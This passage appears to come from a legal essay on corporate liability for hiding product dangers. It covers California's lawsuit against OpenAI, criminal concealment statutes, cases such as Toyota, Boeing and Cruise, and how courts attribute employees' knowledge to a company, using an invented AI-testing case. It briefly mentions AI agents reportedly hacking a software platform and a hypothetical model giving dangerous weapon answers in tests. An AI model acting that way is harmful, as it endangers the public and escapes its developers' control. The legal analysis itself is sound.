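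California is suing OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. No court has ruled on the claims.

Bonta's office says that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public* (2026). "Knowingly" describes the development and testing. OpenAI could have known that its tests were dangerous without realising that its public description of them was wrong, and the allegation that it may have "missed" the warning signs is consistent with that. A fraud claim could depend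 on whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them. The Unfair Competition Law claim can succeed either way if the assurances were likely to mislead people.

Proving knowledge would still help the state. The Unfair Competition Law requires courts to consider wilfulness when they set penalties. For 100,000 violations, the maximum would be $250 million per defendant, but a court could impose a small fraction of that for an honest mistake. Under *Wilson*, knowledge would also support any claim that OpenAI concealed incidents it had a duty to disclose. And when courts decide whether a practice is "unfair", they often weigh the harm against the company's reasons and motives, so proof that OpenAI knowingly accepted the danger to release models sooner would hurt its case.

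The nuisance claim may depend even more on knowledge. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld liability against former lead paint manufacturers that had promoted the paint for use inside homes with actual knowledge of the hazard. OpenAI could argue that the state must likewise prove it actually knew its testing was hazardous. California could answer that the paint companies had only promoted a product that others used, while OpenAI ran the tests itself.

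OpenAI objects that the state is targeting it alone for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). It also says it has published technical and independent reports on the problem and strengthened its safeguards. Other labs' difficulties may be relevant to whether OpenAI's testing was unfair, but they do not show that OpenAI described that testing accurately. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that the FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation, so other companies may face similar questions.

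### Puffery

Companies accused of deceptive advertising often reply that the statement was puffery, a boast so vague that no reasonable customer would rely on it. In *Consumer Advocates v. EchoStar* (2003), a California appeal court found that a satellite television company's promise of "crystal clear digital" video was puffery. The company's claims to offer 50 channels and a programme guide covering up to seven days were not, because a customer could check them.

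By that standard, OpenAI has a good argument that calling safety "core to our mission" is puffery. The alleged assurance about strict controls and constant oversight is much more specific, since testing logs and staff records could show whether anyone was watching. "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" falls in between. "Helps" commits OpenAI to little, but "by default" suggests that protections are switched on, and parents might well rely on that.

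The phrase "no meaningful risk" in the hypothetical case also sounds vague, but readers would be more likely to take it as a finding in a report on 200 trials than on a billboard.

### Risks that were already public

A company can also argue that it concealed nothing because the danger was common knowledge. OpenAI could point out that Florida's main evidence that the company knew of the danger includes a technical report OpenAI published. Florida also relies heavily on press coverage, including July 2024 articles about the rushed testing of GPT-4o. Customers who subscribed later could have read those articles.

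This defence works better against a claim about silence than against one about a misleading advertisement. In *Williams v. Gerber Products* (2008), parents sued over toddler snacks whose packaging showed fruits that the snacks did not contain. The Ninth Circuit held that reasonable customers need not check the small print on the side of the box to correct a misleading impression on the front. A parent who sees an advertisement about teenage safety has even less reason to look for a technical report. Johnson & Johnson also argued that surgeons already knew the dangers of mesh, but it lost the case.

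### Free speech

The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so this defence depends largely on whether the company was trying to sell something. *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) is the closest precedent in California. A campaigner sued Nike under the state's consumer laws over press releases and letters in which it defended working conditions at its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court held that these were commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to persuade people to buy its products. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the case, then dismissed it without deciding the question, and the parties settled.

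OpenAI's statements about how it tests models resemble Nike's statements about how its suppliers made shoes. An essay by Altman on how governments should regulate AI would be harder to treat as advertising. If a court considered the essay protected political speech, the state might have to prove that he knew a factual claim in it was false, or was reckless about its truth.

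## Crimes of hiding a danger from regulators or the public

To convict a company for hiding a danger, a prosecutor almost always has to prove a guilty mind beyond reasonable doubt. Congress has never passed a general criminal law against concealing a product's dangers, though senators proposed one, the Hide No Harm Act, in 2014. Federal prosecutors therefore usually charge companies with deceiving a government agency or defrauding their customers. In California, however, failing to disclose some dangers is itself a crime.

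### California's crime of silence

Section 387 of California's Penal Code applies to companies and to managers with significant responsibility for safety, research or testing. They commit a crime if they have "actual knowledge" of a serious concealed danger in a product or business practice and knowingly fail to report it. Within 15 days they must tell the state's workplace safety agency in writing and warn any employees likely to be exposed. If there is an imminent risk of death or great bodily harm, they must do both immediately. They usually don't have to report a danger they remove before the deadline. Knowingly failing to report is a crime even if no one makes a false statement, but the section does not require anyone to warn customers.

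Section 387 departs from the usual meaning of "actual knowledge" by defining it as having information that would convince a reasonable person in the manager's position that the danger exists. A head of testing who has read convincing results therefore cannot easily excuse herself by saying they did not convince her. She might still argue that nobody can "knowingly" fail to report a danger she does not believe in.

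The federal Consumer Product Safety Act allows civil penalties against companies that "knowingly" fail to report a hazardous product, and it defines that word to include what a reasonable person would have known after taking due care. If a company never tests a phone charger for overheating, although any careful manufacturer would have, it may count as knowing of the fire risk under the act, but not under section 387, because it never had the information. Criminal punishment under the act requires a "knowing and willful" violation.

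Section 387 could cover some AI systems. Its definition of "product" includes intangible goods and services, and a developer's testing could be a "business practice". But the danger must fall under the authority of one of twelve listed agencies, which regulate areas such as vehicles, aircraft, medicines, consumer goods and workplaces. The software in a driverless car would qualify, and so would a diagnostic model that the Food and Drug Administration regulates as a medical device. A general-purpose chatbot might not qualify, because none of the agencies regulates AI models as such.

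The danger must also be severe, meaning that normal or reasonably foreseeable use creates a "substantial probability" of death, great bodily harm or serious exposure to a hazardous substance. In the invented case, the six dangerous answers would kill nobody unless a user also wanted to build the weapon and succeeded. A prosecutor would struggle to call that a substantial probability. The section would apply more clearly if a developer let an experimental model control a robot arm near its staff and the logs recorded the arm repeatedly swinging at people. The workplace agency has authority over that danger, and the head of testing would have to report it and warn her colleagues.

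### Federal crimes of deceiving an agency

The broadest federal offence is 18 U.S.C. 1001, which covers false statements and documents in any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. Unlike the loan statute in *Thompson*, it separately covers concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", so a misleading half-truth can be a crime. Courts generally require that the defendant had a legal duty to disclose the concealed fact. The defendant must also act "knowingly and willfully", and since 2014 the Justice Department has accepted that "willfully" means knowing the conduct is unlawful.

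A second offence, 18 U.S.C. 1519, covers anyone who knowingly falsifies, hides or destroys a record with the intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" a federal investigation or other agency matter, even if the investigation has not started. The required intent is to affect the inquiry, not to hide a danger, so a manager who is certain that a product is safe still commits the offence if he falsifies a test log to stop investigators from asking questions.

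Congress wrote a narrower offence for vehicle safety. Under FindLaw's *49 U.S.C. § 30170*, a person commits the offence by violating section 1001 in a required report with "the specific intention of misleading" the Secretary of Transportation about a defect that has already killed or seriously injured someone. People who correct the report within a reasonable time are not punished under this section unless they knew, when they broke the law, that the violation would lead to a fatal or serious accident. The Justice Department can bring a case only if the Secretary asks for one. Section 1519 has none of these limits and carries a longer maximum sentence, which may be why prosecutors did not charge any of the three car companies discussed below with the vehicle-safety offence.

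| Law | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Penal Code, section 387 | Not reporting a serious concealed danger | Having information that would convince a reasonable person, and knowingly failing to report | Three years' imprisonment for a manager, $1 million fine for a company |
| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Lying to a federal agency or concealing a material fact from it | Knowing and wilful | Five years in most cases |
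| 18 U.S.C. 1519 | Falsifying, hiding or destroying records | Knowledge, and intent to impede, obstruct or influence | 20 years |
| 49 U.S.C. 30170 | Violating section 1001 in a vehicle-safety report | As for section 1001, plus specific intent to mislead about a harmful defect | 15 years |
| Consumer Product Safety Act, civil penalty | Not reporting a hazardous product | Actual knowledge, or what a reasonable person taking due care would have known | $15 million for a related series of violations, adjusted for inflation |

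The federal offences would not normally apply to the reports that AI developers must make under the California, New York and Illinois laws, because those reports go to state officials. The offences would apply to a developer's responses in the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the industry. If the agency asked the developer in the invented case for its test results, and an employee deleted the six dangerous answers to avoid follow-up questions, the employee could be guilty under section 1519 even if he sincerely thought the answers were trivial.

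### Toyota and General Motors

In August 2009 a floor mat trapped the accelerator of a Lexus near San Diego, and the crash killed a family of four. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, recalled eight models and assured the public that it had addressed the "root cause" of unintended acceleration. But it knew from its own tests that floor mats were just as likely to trap the accelerator in other models, including the best-selling Corolla. It also knew that some of its pedals could stick for a different reason.

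The strongest evidence of intent concerned the sticking pedals. Toyota's engineers had ordered the supplier to change the design, then cancelled the change in October 2009. They told American staff about the cancellation orally and instructed them to write nothing down. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation* (2014), they did this to keep the vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), from learning about the pedals. Toyota later gave the public, NHTSA and Congress a false account of when it had discovered the problem.

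Prosecutors charged Toyota with wire fraud for misleading its customers. Wire fraud requires an intent to defraud. Toyota admitted the facts and paid $1.2 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but later drop it if the company keeps its promises. Toyota's promises included accepting an independent monitor.

General Motors (GM) knew about a faulty ignition switch for a decade before the period covered by its criminal charges. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine and could disable the airbags. Engineers knew before production began in 2002 that the switch turned too easily. In 2005 GM told the public that the fault was not a safety concern, and it rejected an improvement to the key that would have cost less than a dollar per car.

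The charges cover GM's conduct only from the spring of 2012. By then, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges* (2015), GM staff investigating crashes had learned that the switch could stop the airbags from working, and some supervisors and lawyers knew too. The law gave GM five days to report a safety defect, but GM took about 20 months. During that time it never corrected its 2005 assurance, and used cars with the faulty switch were sold with GM's certification that their ignition systems met all safety standards. GM also gave NHTSA at least two incomplete presentations about how promptly it dealt with defects. It has acknowledged 15 deaths from the defect.

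Prosecutors charged GM with one count of scheming to conceal material facts from NHTSA and one count of wire fraud. GM too admitted the facts and received a deferred prosecution agreement, and it forfeited $900 million. The government's forfeiture complaint (2015) describes that money as a substitute for the proceeds of the wire fraud. Deceiving customers can cost a company far more than deceiving a regulator, because prosecutors can pursue what the company earned from the deception.

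### Boeing and its technical pilot

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS forced their noses down. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). To be guilty of conspiracy, a defendant must knowingly join an agreement and intend the crime to succeed. Prosecutors alleged that Boeing had withheld essential details of how MCAS worked from the FAA group evaluating the aircraft, according to JURIST's *DOJ announces multi-billion dollar settlement with Boeing over 737 MAX fraud* (2021). Pilots' manuals and training materials also omitted those details.

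Boeing admitted misleading the regulator and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Jaeger reported in Compliance Week that only $243.6 million of this was a criminal penalty. Airlines received $1.77 billion and the victims' families $500 million. Prosecutors did not require a monitor because they attributed the concealment to specific individuals, according to the legal news service PubKGroup.

Prosecutors tried only one individual, Mark Forkner, the 737 MAX's former chief technical pilot. They accused him of misleading the FAA about how much training pilots would need, and so saving Boeing tens of millions of dollars in penalties it would have owed to airlines (Koenig, *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*, 2022). In 2016 Boeing had changed MCAS to let it act more forcefully. Prosecutors said Forkner had learned of the change and should have told the FAA. Forkner said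 he had not learned of it, and his lawyers' slides, Gerger Hennessy Martin's *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022), add that the FAA already knew.

The best-known evidence was a November 2016 message in which Forkner told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The message suggested he had learned that an earlier statement was wrong, but it did not prove that he knew this when he made the statement, or that he later kept quiet in order to deceive anyone. The jury acquitted him of all four counts of wire fraud in less than two hours, according to AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*.

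In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken its agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In May 2025 prosecutors offered to drop the charge in return for a further $1.1 billion, made up of a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the victims' families and $455 million for compliance, safety and quality programmes. O'Connor approved the dismissal that November because he thought he had no power to refuse, although he said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Newsmax, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). An appeal court upheld his decision in March 2026 and refused in May to rehear the families' case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

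### Uber's security chief

Joseph Sullivan, Uber's head of security, is one of the few executives a jury has convicted of hiding a problem from a regulator. In November 2016 he testified to the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating Uber's data security after an earlier breach. Ten days later, hackers told him they had stolen more data, which turned out to include records of about 57 million people. Uber paid the hackers $100,000. Sullivan arranged for them to sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data, and he did not tell the Commission about the theft.

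In October 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing Federal Trade Commission proceedings and of misprision, the crime of knowing about someone else's felony and concealing it. Prosecutors did not charge him over Uber's weak security. Obstruction required an improper purpose. For misprision, he had to know of the hackers' crime and take an active step to hide it, so silence alone was not enough. The nondisclosure agreements, which falsely stated that the hackers had taken no data, were strong evidence of both offenses. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeal court upheld the convictions in 2025. Uber admitted that its staff had failed to report the breach to the Commission, and avoided prosecution by cooperating.

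### The Cruise crash report

The closest case to AI safety reporting involved Cruise, GM's driverless car subsidiary. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Early news reports wrongly blamed Cruise for the first collision, and Cruise's managers focused on correcting them. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report. The firm found that Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning, and that more than 100 employees had heard about it before the company met regulators that day.

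Cruise's staff planned to show NHTSA a video and let it "speak for itself". The internet connection was poor, and the employee presenting the video paused it at the moment of impact and never resumed it. Nobody mentioned the dragging. At 1:40 p.m. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video. At 2:37 p.m. it filed the written report that NHTSA requires within a day of such a crash. Cruise was supposed to give "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on the form, but it left out the dragging.

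A paralegal wrote the report and said he had not known about the dragging at the time. He sent a draft to two company lawyers and the communications director. Someone changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed whether to mention that the car had moved again. The next report, due after ten days, repeated the account and added that there were no updates. Cruise first described the dragging in a written crash report to NHTSA on 3 November, after GM pressed it to.

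NHTSA acted on the omission first, with a *Consent Order* in September 2024. The agency asserted in the order that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both reports. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty, which did not depend on whether anyone had meant to mislead the agency.

In November 2024 prosecutors criminally charged Cruise under section 1519 with giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. At a trial they would have had to prove that someone whose state of mind counted as Cruise's knew the record was false and had that intent.

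Knowledge would have been easier to prove. The report needed approval from the deputy general counsel, who, according to Quinn Emanuel, had recognised the significance of the dragging before the meeting with NHTSA.

Cruise had a serious defence on intent because it had sent the regulator the footage an hour earlier, which a company trying to hide something would not usually do. Some employees told the investigators that they thought the form asked only about the collision. Quinn Emanuel did not accept that reading, but after reviewing more than 205,000 documents and interviewing 88 people, the firm concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had "sought to intentionally mislead" regulators.

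Prosecutors could have answered that section 1519 also covers an intent to influence an investigation, and that Cruise might have wanted the written record to focus on the other driver. They could also have noted that Cruise left the report uncorrected for three weeks after an NHTSA official complained about the missing information on 13 October. Some employees had heard that colleagues were relieved when another regulator, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, did not notice the dragging. That would be some evidence of Cruise's attitude to regulators, but it is second-hand and not about the report to NHTSA.

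No jury had to decide, because Cruise admitted the charge. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, adopt a safety compliance programme and report to prosecutors each year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It would avoid prosecution if it kept to the agreement for three years. The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion ten months earlier. Neither is as reliable evidence of intent as a contested verdict would have been, because Cruise was paying Quinn Emanuel and made the admission to avoid a trial.

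### Charges over the report, not the danger

Prosecutors charged Cruise, Toyota, GM and Boeing over what the companies had told regulators or customers. They did not charge Cruise with injuring the pedestrian, or the other three with homicide, although people died in each of those cases.

In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to Just Security, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and charged only the backup driver, who had been streaming a video. The San Francisco crash was less deadly, but the company involved had also filed a false report.

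A false report is usually easier to prove than a crime based on the danger itself. The charge in the Ford Pinto case depended partly on how serious the risk was, and engineers can honestly disagree about that. If a company has lied, prosecutors can compare its internal records with what it told the regulator. They don't have to prove that anyone thought the product was dangerous.

The unpredictability of AI models would give developers less protection against charges of hiding a danger. If a developer saw its model help with a weapon in a test and then told an agency that this never happened, it cannot blame the false statement on the model's unpredictability.

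Judge O'Connor treated the people killed in the 737 MAX crashes as victims of Boeing's conspiracy to deceive the FAA. According to the families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the judge reasoned that if Boeing had told the FAA the truth, pilots would have received training that would have prevented the crashes.

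### Why companies settle and individuals go to trial

A conviction often harms a company more than a fine does. Boeing is a major defence contractor, and a conviction would have barred it from future government contracts, according to the trade publication HSToday. A deferred prosecution agreement lets a company admit the facts without being convicted.

Companies can also offer prosecutors things that most individuals cannot. Cruise received credit for sharing the results of its internal investigation, handing over some confidential legal documents and making witnesses available. It also ensured that the employees it considered responsible no longer worked there.

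Prosecutors also have reasons to settle, including the risk of losing at trial. When they dropped the Boeing charge, they argued that a jury might acquit the company entirely, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). UPS and FedEx were both accused of shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies. UPS settled for $40 million, while FedEx went to trial and prosecutors dropped the case after four days. Just Security notes that the judge had reportedly doubted whether they could prove what FedEx knew and intended.

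An individual may face prison and has less to bargain with than a company, so may choose to risk a trial. Prosecutors must then prove what that person knew, which is difficult when the information is spread among several people. Forkner said Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change to MCAS, and the paralegal at Cruise said he had not known about the dragging. Prosecutors charged no individuals at Toyota, GM or Cruise. At Uber, by contrast, Sullivan himself had testified to the regulator, learned of the new breach and helped arrange the false agreements.

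The outcome can also depend on which offence is charged. In 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted two executives of failing to report that dehumidifiers made by the Chinese company Gree could catch fire. They were the first individuals convicted of this crime under the Consumer Product Safety Act. The jury acquitted them of wire fraud and conspiracy to defraud the government, which both required proof of an intent to deceive.

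## Whose knowledge counts as the company's

Mark Forkner and the paralegal at Cruise both said that colleagues had never told them the crucial fact. That defence can clear an individual, but it may not clear the company, which also employs the colleagues who knew. "Attribution" is the legal term for the rules that decide whose acts and state of mind count as the company's.

A new version of the invented case shows how much the choice of rule matters. The developer is selling its model to a federal agency, and the contract requires it to disclose by Friday any dangerous answers found in testing. A tester knows about the six dangerous answers but has never heard of the requirement. A manager knows about the requirement but not the answers. An executive who knows about neither signs a report of "no meaningful risk", and the agency pays. All three are honest, but if they had shared what they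 knew, the agency would have received an accurate report.

### Employees' crimes

An American company can be guilty of a federal crime because a single employee committed it. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *New York Central R. R. v. United States* (1909). The railway's published price for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds. Its traffic managers agreed by letter to refund 5 cents to keep a Detroit dealer from shipping his sugar by water. Such refunds were a federal crime. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager $6,000 and the railway $108,000.

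The railway objected that neither its board nor its shareholders had authorised a crime, so the fine would punish innocent shareholders. The Court answered that a company profits from its agents' work and can act only through them, so their knowledge and purposes can count as its own. It added that the laws against refunds had not worked while only individuals faced punishment.

The statute in that case expressly attributed employees' acts to the railway, but federal courts have since applied the principle to crimes in general. The employee can be junior and can have disobeyed instructions, as long as he was doing his job and meant at least partly to benefit the company. Hasnas (2010), in *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz*, calls the decision a serious mistake. He argues that punishing one party for another's crime contradicts the ethical values behind Anglo-American criminal law,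 and he would abolish corporate criminal liability.

The rule is broad, but it still requires at least one guilty employee. If the tester had known about the contract and kept quiet to help the developer get paid, her guilt would be attributed to the company, however junior she was.

### Adding up what employees know

The First Circuit went further in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks must report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer, James McDonough, handed one teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena.

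The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew at work. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and others knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it for poor internal communication. The appeal court upheld the instruction because large companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not escape liability by doing so. By this reasoning, the developer in the invented case knew about the model's six dangerous answers and knew it had to disclose them by Friday.

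But the bank's crime also required wilfulness. The judge allowed the jury to find wilfulness either in one employee's deliberate failure to report or in "flagrant organizational indifference". There was evidence of both. One teller testified that her head teller knew a withdrawal was reportable but chose not to report it because McDonough was "a good customer". But the jury acquitted that head teller and a colleague, so it may have convicted the bank for its indifference as an organization.

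In *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (2010), the D.C. Circuit rejected collective knowledge under the False Claims Act, the statute at issue in *SuperValu*. The contractor, SAIC, advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactively contaminated materials and had promised to avoid conflicts of interest, but it also worked for companies involved in such recycling. The trial judge told the jury to treat everything SAIC's employees knew as one pool of information. The D.C. Circuit set aside a judgment of about $6.5 million because that instruction allowed the jury to find that SAIC acted knowingly even if no individual knew about both jobs and the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts.

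Congress had deliberately excluded honest mistakes and ordinary negligence from the act, and pooling knowledge would have brought them back in. But the court still allowed the government to argue that a contractor's structure could be evidence of recklessness or deliberate ignorance if it prevented the contractor from learning that its claims were false. The agency in the invented case would therefore want to know why the tester's results never reached the executive. A policy of keeping bad results away from anyone who signs reports might be enough, but a lost email would not.

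Courts are even less willing to combine employees' states of mind to create an intent to defraud. If two employees each know half of a door code, it makes sense to say that their employer knows the whole code, but combining the intentions of employees who each want to tell the truth does not produce an intent to deceive.

### The tobacco judgment

A court that refuses to combine the states of mind of several innocent employees can still infer that a particular executive had the required state of mind. In 1999 the federal government sued the main American cigarette makers for racketeering, alleging decades of mail and wire fraud. The companies argued on appeal that the trial judge had wrongly found a "collective intent" to defraud without finding that any individual had that intent.

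The D.C. Circuit (2009) was "dubious" of collective intent but upheld the finding of fraud, because the evidence also showed what particular executives knew. In 1971, for example, the president of Philip Morris denied on television that smoking endangered pregnant women or their babies, although his head of research had told him otherwise two years earlier.

Most of the evidence was less direct. The court described a typical pattern in which company research shows that smoking is addictive, employees accept the finding in internal memos, and a senior executive then publicly denies it. A judge may infer that the executive was lying even without proof that the memos reached him. Philip Morris's parent company, Altria Group, asked the Supreme Court to review the case. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010), it asked whether a company can have an intent to defraud without evidence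 that any particular individual had it. The Court declined to hear the case.

The inference is strong when a fact is common knowledge inside a company and central to its business. The inference would be weak against an executive who had missed one tester's results from one week. If the six answers had appeared in staff presentations for a year, it would be much harder to believe the executive had never heard of them.

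### Which employees count in investors' lawsuits

In Rule 10b-5 cases, the federal appeal courts disagree about whose scienter counts as the company's. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, has one of the narrowest rules, which was applied in a 2026 trial over Exxon's 2015 annual report. Investors alleged that the report overstated Exxon's oil reserves and the value of its gas assets. According to Goodwin's *Securities Snapshot* (2026), the judge told the jury that Exxon could have the required state of mind only if a single official had it and that official had made, ordered or approved the statement, or supplied information or wording for it. The jury cleared Exxon and three of its former officers, but the verdict does not show whether this instruction affected the outcome.

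Orrick's *Circuits Split on When to Impute Employees' Knowledge to Corporation* explains that the Second, Seventh and Ninth Circuits are more generous to investors at the start of a case, sometimes letting them show a strong inference of corporate scienter without identifying the guilty individual. The Seventh Circuit gave the hypothetical example of General Motors announcing that it had sold a million sport utility vehicles when it had sold none. Someone senior enough to know the truth must have approved such an announcement.

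This approach makes it easier for investors to sue before they have seen internal documents, but it does not let them prove the company's state of mind by combining the knowledge of employees who each acted innocently. In *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), shareholders alleged that employees knew a company's surgical gowns had failed tests while the company praised the gowns in public. The Second Circuit rejected the claim because the shareholders had not adequately connected those employees with the people responsible for the statements. Investors who know only that an AI developer's testers had seen bad results could lose for the same reason.

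The Sixth Circuit chose a middle position in a 2014 case about Omnicare, the company in the Supreme Court case on opinions. It worried that the Fifth Circuit's rule would encourage executives who speak for a company to stay ignorant. But it also thought it wrong to hold a company liable because a junior employee in another country knew something. It therefore counts the state of mind of three groups:

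- whoever made the statement
- whoever authorised, reviewed or approved it, or supplied material for it
- senior executives and directors who ratified, tolerated or recklessly disregarded it afterwards

The last group could matter if the executive in the invented case was honest on Friday but learned of the six answers on Monday and left the report online.

Two years later the Sixth Circuit separated knowledge from the rest of scienter. An executive at the cable maker General Cable allegedly knew about theft and accounting errors in Brazil in January 2012 but did not tell the company until September. Simpson Thacher (2016) reports that the court attributed his knowledge to the company but not his state of mind, so any recklessness in passing on his division's figures did not count as the company's.

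### Officers who did not know

American law can also make an executive personally guilty without proof of knowledge. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors had found rats in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Its president, John Park, said he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act because he had the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the problem and had failed to do so. An officer has a defence if he was powerless to prevent the violation.

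Park was fined only $250, but the rule can lead to prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg-company executives, although the government had no evidence that they knew their eggs carried salmonella.

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois impose penalties on developers and contain no such rule for officers. But the act used against Park covers medical devices, including some diagnostic models. If the labelling of such a model were misleading about its error rate, an executive responsible for the labelling could be guilty of a misdemeanour without having seen the test results.

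### England

English criminal law traditionally attributed guilt to a company only through its most senior people. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price when it had only full-price packets on the shelves, which the branch manager had failed to check. Tesco had a defence if the offence was the fault of "another person" and the company itself had taken proper care. The House of Lords held that the branch manager counted as another person, because only those who controlled the company, such as its directors, were its "directing mind". The rule makes large companies harder to convict, because their directors are furthest from the daily work.

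The Privy Council took a more flexible approach in *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand. Two investment managers had used their company's authority to buy a large stake in another business without telling the board. The law required an investor to disclose such a stake as soon as it knew it had one. Lord Hoffmann held that the managers' knowledge counted as the company's, because otherwise a board could avoid the duty by ignoring what its managers bought. Under this approach, the purpose of each law determines whose knowledge matters. If a law required developers to report dangerous test results as soon as they knew of them, a court might well count the head of testing's knowledge as the developer's.

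Parliament has since reduced the importance of *Tesco*. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company is guilty of fraud or another economic crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the organisation, a definition that resembles California's test for a managing agent. A government bill introduced in 2025 proposed extending this rule to all crimes. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes the senior manager rule as the general English test. If a developer's head of testing dishonestly hid the six answers to win a contract, the developer would probably be guilty of fraud under the new rule, but might have escaped liability under *Tesco*.

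The same act created the offence of failing to prevent fraud, which has applied to large organisations since September 2025. It applies when anyone acting for the organisation, including a junior employee, commits fraud intending to benefit it. The prosecutor does not have to prove that any manager knew. The organisation is guilty unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. But someone must have dishonestly committed the fraud, so the offence does not cover a chain of innocent mistakes.

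### Australia

Australia's Criminal Code allows prosecutors to look for fault in the organisation itself. For many federal crimes, they can prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. "Culture" includes practices as well as written policies, so a safety manual would not protect a developer that routinely ignored it. For crimes of negligence, the Code expressly allows a court to add together the conduct of several employees. Prosecutors have rarely used the culture provisions, partly because an organisation's culture is hard to prove.

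Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, instead treats a company's systems, policies and practices as showing what the company intends and knows, a theory she calls "systems intentionality". Suppose a developer automatically files test results in an archive and sends its executives a report template with "no meaningful risk" already filled in. On Bant's theory, a court could conclude that the company means to reassure the public whatever its tests find, even if nobody now working there designed the process. If the results went missing once because someone mistyped an address, there would be no system from which to infer an intention.

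The High Court of Australia examined a business process of this kind in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). A college enrolled students who paid with government loans, and some of its recruiters behaved badly. As safeguards, the college telephoned new students to check that they wanted to enrol, and withdrew inactive students before they owed any money. In 2015 it dropped both safeguards, which increased its revenue and left people with debts for courses they never took. The Court held that the college had acted unconscionably and that a senior executive had been knowingly involved.

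The decision supports Bant's view that the design of a process can be strong evidence of what a company was willing to accept. It does not go as far as her theory, because executives knew about the risks and unconscionable conduct does not require intent to cause harm. An Australian court could still rely on the decision against a developer that removed a safety review because the review kept delaying releases.

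### The European Union

In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered a fine of about €14 million on a German property company that had kept tenants' personal data for too long. The Court rejected the company's argument that, under German law, the authority first had to attribute the breach to an identified individual. The breach must be intentional or negligent, but the authority does not have to show that management took part in it or knew about it. A company is responsible for anyone who acts on its behalf in the course of its business. It can be fined even if it did not realise that its conduct was unlawful, provided it should have realised.

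This reasoning would probably apply to Article 101 of the AI Act, which also requires intent or negligence. If the developer in the invented case sent the European Commission a misleading report, the executive's ignorance would not protect the developer, because a careful company would have asked its testers for the results.

The judgment might also help companies fined under Article 99. That article treats intent and negligence only as factors in setting the amount of a fine, but the Court relied partly on a similar list in data-protection law when it held that there can be no fine without fault. A company could argue that Article 99 too requires at least negligence.

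The table gives the result under the main rules if the tester, the manager and the executive are all honest.

| Rule | Whose state of mind or conduct counts | Is the developer liable? |
|---|---|---|
| US employer liability | Any employee doing his job partly for the company's benefit | No, because no employee is guilty |
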